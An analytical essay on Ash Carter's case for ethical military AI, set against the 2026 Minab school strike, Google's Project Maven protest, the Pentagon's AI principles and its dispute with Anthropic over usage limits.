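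Carter did not rely on tests alone. In his nuclear example, the people who guarded the bombs could not list every possible failure, so they used several safeguards at once. For AI, this would mean restricting a system to conditions like those in its tests, monitoring it after deployment and withdrawing it when its surroundings change. Carter says less about these later stages than about the work before deployment, although they matter at least as much for software that changes often and faces an adaptive enemy.

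### Rivals without the same limits

At the Council event, Audrey Kurth Cronin, a professor at American University, raised the military objection that AI with built-in human control might be slower than an adversary's. She asked the panel where the political power for an ethical approach would come from, short of a major accident. Carter called the question incisive but mostly defended government as a force for good, and did not address the point about speed.

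In the essay, Carter thought China and other possible opponents were unlikely to observe the same scruples as the United States. He held that this would not put the United States at a disadvantage, because "good engineering design can accommodate both high performance and good ethics." His view of China had hardened by then. In 2019 he had hoped that "a little luck" and good management could avoid a zero-sum competition, but in 2022 he wrote of a titanic struggle.

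Carter is right about much of the work he recommends. Auditing training data happens long before a battle, so it doesn't delay an attack. It may also improve performance, since a missile that hits a school by mistake has failed to hit its military target. His argument is weaker for checks made just before an attack. If a launcher will drive away in two minutes and confirming its identity takes five, the side that confirms will sometimes lose the target. Better sensors may shorten the check, but Carter offers no reason to think that engineering can always remove the choice between confirming a target and striking it in time.

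A more candid answer would be that the United States should sometimes accept the disadvantage, as it does when it obeys the law of war against enemies who ignore it. In their joint 2020 article for Defense One, the four former secretaries of defense wanted the Pentagon to lead in setting standards to ensure that military AI does what its users intend and does not increase the risk of escalation. A country gains little from a fast system that starts a war by mistake, so even a ruthless rival has some reason to want limits, though it may not adopt them.

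### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. In March, officials told The Washington Post that an initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably because of an intelligence error on the target list (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

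In public, the Pentagon has said much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Investigators submitted findings to his command in April. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). An official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, the broadcaster KEYT reported. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would stay closed at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School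 Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). As of early December, it still appears to be unpublished.

AI's part in the deaths remains uncertain. American forces made heavy use of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combines radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture of the battlefield and suggests which unit should attack a target and with what munitions. But former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people for the Minab error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. Analysts had overlooked new walls and a separate entrance in satellite pictures, as well as public information about the school.

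Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts may be true, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly listed years before. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon maintains that human commanders decide on all strikes. In these statements, Petraeus and the Pentagon reject the excuse that Carter imagined, but they do not name anyone who will answer for the decision.

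Outdated data, the best-supported cause, is on Carter's list of flaws to look for. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. An audit before deployment would not have been enough, since a building's use can change after the building is added to a database. Someone has to keep checking the data, and faster targeting leaves less time for that. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures in the targeting process, so asking only whether the AI made the mistake is too narrow.

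After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. This is close to Carter's idea of using AI to check AI, although Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases on its own. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might still not ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

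Carter's methods might have caught the outdated data, but they could not have made the Pentagon publish what it found, because he assumed the Secretary would face reporters the next morning. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause after grave civilian harm, submit to an independent audit and give a public account.

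## Google, Project Maven and the case for working with the Pentagon

Carter's checks on AI require people who understand the software, and most of them work for private companies. As Secretary of Defense, he set up three bodies to strengthen the Pentagon's ties with them.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 as DIUx, with the x for "experimental", and soon added offices in Boston and Austin. Its staff posted plain descriptions of problems from the armed services, and companies answered with a short pitch instead of a full proposal. DIU could sign a contract for a prototype within a few months because the law exempts such agreements from most purchasing rules. If the prototype worked, the military could buy more without a new competition.

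The unit had little money of its own. Carter requested $30 million for it in 2016, when the Pentagon's research and development budget was nearly $72 billion. An interviewer asked why it did not have a three-star general and a staff of 500. In *Remarks by Secretary Carter at the Defense One Tech Summit*, Carter replied that the unit was a funnel into the whole $72 billion, and that its main job was to show inventive people where they could contribute to the department's work. He also wanted the government to make decisions and allocate money at closer to the speed of a private company.

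The Defense Digital Service hired programmers from companies such as Google and Palantir for what Carter called a "tour of duty". They improved data sharing between the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs so that veterans could get their benefits. A related program invited vetted hackers to test the Pentagon's security. More than 1,400 registered, and they had found over 100 bugs by the time Carter spoke.

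Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that included Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. Carter wanted its members to tell him what had worked in their own businesses. "I'm not expecting them to know about defense," he said. "I know about defense."

Carter described technology companies' reaction as overwhelmingly positive. He had heard two reservations, that government would be too clunky to deal with and that it might impose restrictions on people who valued an open internet. By 2018 he was speaking of a "hunger" among most technology employees to be part of something bigger than their firms. He had good evidence that many of them would serve, but much of it came from people willing to meet the Secretary of Defense. The reservations he listed did not include a moral objection to helping the military fight, which thousands of Google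 employees raised in 2018.

### Project Maven and the Google letter

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, three months after Carter left office. Its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch, so engineers trained software to find and label objects such as vehicles in the footage. Google supplied some of the machine-learning tools.

In the spring of 2018, about 3,100 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Project Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for warfare. Executives had assured the staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They did not want to assist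 surveillance that might lead to deaths, and they did not accept that Google could pass the moral responsibility for its technology to a customer. They also expected the work to damage users' trust in Google and make it harder for the company to hire.

A former Pentagon official responded to the Google employees' letter in Just Security's *Google Employees’ Ire Over DoD’s AI Work Shows Need to Bridge Tech*. He respected the letter, but argued that if AI could reduce human error in intelligence work and so reduce civilian deaths, an ethical person might feel obliged to use it. He thought opponents of the drone wars should press for a debate about the wars and the powers that Congress had given the president. His argument about error depends on how well the software works, and later figures for Maven's accuracy, which were well below those for human analysts, give it little support. Software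 can still be useful on footage that nobody would otherwise have watched.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Project Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. A few days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had won most of what they asked for, but in February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance.

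### Carter's replies to the employees

Carter gave his Aspen lecture two months after Google's announcement. In the text that the Belfer Center published, he imagines addressing the employees at a Google town hall and urging them to reconsider.

Carter would have begun by telling Google's employees that his 2012 directive bound the Pentagon. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so it did not apply to Maven's software, which labeled objects in video for an analyst to look at. Carter had told his audience that the directive covered more than weapons.

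Carter could have argued more soundly that the law of war binds a commander who orders a strike, no matter who or what labeled the truck in the video. That still would not have answered the employees, who objected to Google taking part in war at all and had not accused the Pentagon of breaking its rules. They were also right that the technology would be used more directly in killing, as Maven's role in the 2026 war with Iran showed.

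Carter also asked who could steer the Pentagon better than people "immersed in this technology", and told them to be like the atomic scientists instead of "sitting on the sidelines". His argument has some merit, because engineers who stay on the project may notice problems that those who have left will not, such as software that fails in haze or that nobody has tested on a new kind of truck. Google's withdrawal also didn't end Maven, which continued with other contractors.

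But the atomic scientists are a mixed precedent. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues on the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he first published surrender terms and Japan refused them. The petition never reached him. The weapon might not have existed without these scientists, yet they could not set conditions on its use. A software engineer at a contractor is much easier to replace and may not have the clearance to learn what the military does with her code.

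Insiders have more influence when they can credibly threaten to leave. Google employees got the company to adopt written limits by refusing to go along, an approach Carter treated as the opposite of steering. Those limits applied to Google but not the Pentagon and lasted less than seven years, and the engineers could not control the result whether they stayed or left.

Finally, Carter would have asked the employees whether they were comfortable working for the People's Liberation Army. He said they already did so indirectly, because Google worked "in and for China", where the ruling party recognizes no boundary between civilian and military work.

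The Chinese state can indeed compel companies on its territory to cooperate, and Google's management owed an explanation for turning down the Pentagon while seeking business in Beijing. But an engineer in California who refused to work on Maven might never have worked on anything for China, and in the same month as the lecture about 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting against a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. If the employees were inconsistent, they could have resolved it by refusing both kinds of work. They did not have to defend Google's other conduct to object to Maven on grounds of conscience.

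Carter would have done better to argue that the Chinese military may gain the lead if American engineers stay away. That argument gives engineers who care about the outcome a reason to help, although it will not persuade those who think that taking part is wrong in itself.

### From Carter's institutions to the Pentagon's AI principles

Although Carter had not recruited the Defense Innovation Board for its moral advice, in October 2019 it proposed a set of ethical principles for all military AI. The Google protest was probably part of the reason. In February 2020, under Secretary Mark Esper, the department formally adopted five principles, as Lopez reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020):

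- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. (The board had written "avoid".)
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has well-defined uses, and testers check it for those uses throughout its life.
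- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

These principles apply both in and outside combat, so they cover software like Maven's. This filled the gap in Carter's argument about the directive some eighteen months after he made it. Their traceability principle concerns how people built and documented a system, which is close to what Carter accepted in 2022 and much less than the step-by-step tracing he demanded in 2018.

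The principles now appear in ordinary Pentagon rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19*, an instruction on using AI in public affairs, repeats the duty to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and cites the 2020 memorandum. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as it is in the 2012 directive, and the principles set no penalty for ignoring them.

DIU went into more practical detail in its responsible AI guidelines of November 2021, which are worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. Before any work begins, the buyer and the company have to write down what the task is, how they will know whether AI does it better than the existing method, where the data came from and who might be harmed. They also have to settle who is accountable for the system and how to go back to the old method if it fails. Carter's *Daedalus* essay, published a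 few months later, calls for many of the same precautions but is less specific about who would be accountable.

Carter deserves credit for creating the two bodies that did this work. The principles and worksheets themselves came from people who served after him.

The institutions have fared unevenly since. Nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned in the spring of 2025. DIU is still responsible for bringing commercial technology into the military. A reform in January 2026 made it one of six innovation organizations under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. The Defense Innovation Board is not among the six.

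The Pentagon does not appear to have repealed the 2020 principles, but their standing is doubtful. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with it and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, apparently including the principles. A section on "responsible AI" is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend.

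### The dispute with Anthropic

In the same memorandum, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language bars companies from adding their own restrictions. Defense One (2026) pointed out that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to all military force.

The order affected Anthropic, a company that had already chosen to work with the Pentagon. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies.

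The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used the model. The Pentagon knew of the terms when it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall it asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

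Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on practical grounds. He said current AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026) and offered to help the Pentagon improve them. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have removed his concern about surveillance.

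The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, according to DW. Its main complaint was that a supplier wanted a say. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. The department has a serious argument, because Hegseth answers to the president and Congress while a company's executives answer to neither, and a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier who might object in the middle of an operation. Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him he would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belonged to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

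Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused, and on the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract language.

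Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes to label it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model and noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

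The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court does not appear to have decided yet, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, given its record. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government have been warmer. Other agencies have discussed or begun using its newer Mythos model, and in early September the Commerce Secretary said the company was back in Trump's favor,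 according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

### What the dispute does to the case for engagement

Parts of this story fit Carter's argument well. Anthropic knew things about Claude that the Pentagon had reason to want to know. In January Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", including the ways they fail. Anthropic could write limits into its terms only because it had agreed to do military work, and the Pentagon worked under them for well over a year. The limit on weapons was also stricter than the 2012 directive, which lets officials approve autonomous weapons after senior review.

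But the limits held only as long as the Pentagon accepted them. It had other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Carter told engineers that their knowledge would let them guide the department, but he did not discuss what would happen if it rejected their guidance and punished them for offering it. Anthropic told the appeals court that canceled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, or billions. A smaller company would have to think hard before raising the same concern.

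The dispute also reversed the roles in Carter's account of ethical design. He had expected the buyer to insist on safeguards and the engineers to complain that they were impossible. In 2026 the supplier wanted the restrictions, and the buyer made their removal a condition of purchase. The Pentagon can use its purchasing power to remove safeguards as well as to require them, so Carter's method works only if the Pentagon wants safeguards.

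Both Anthropic and the Pentagon could quote Carter's 2018 lecture in their own support. He said that some of the moral guidance on technology would have to come directly from entrepreneurs and companies, which sounds like Amodei's position. He also told engineers to trust that the Pentagon was governed by its own rules, which is roughly what Hegseth asked of Anthropic. Carter never said whose judgment should prevail when a company and the department disagree.

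On 26 February, the day before the deadline, more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits on military use of Google's Gemini models. Their request for conditions on the work was much closer to what Carter had urged than the 2018 employees' call for Google to get out of the business of war.
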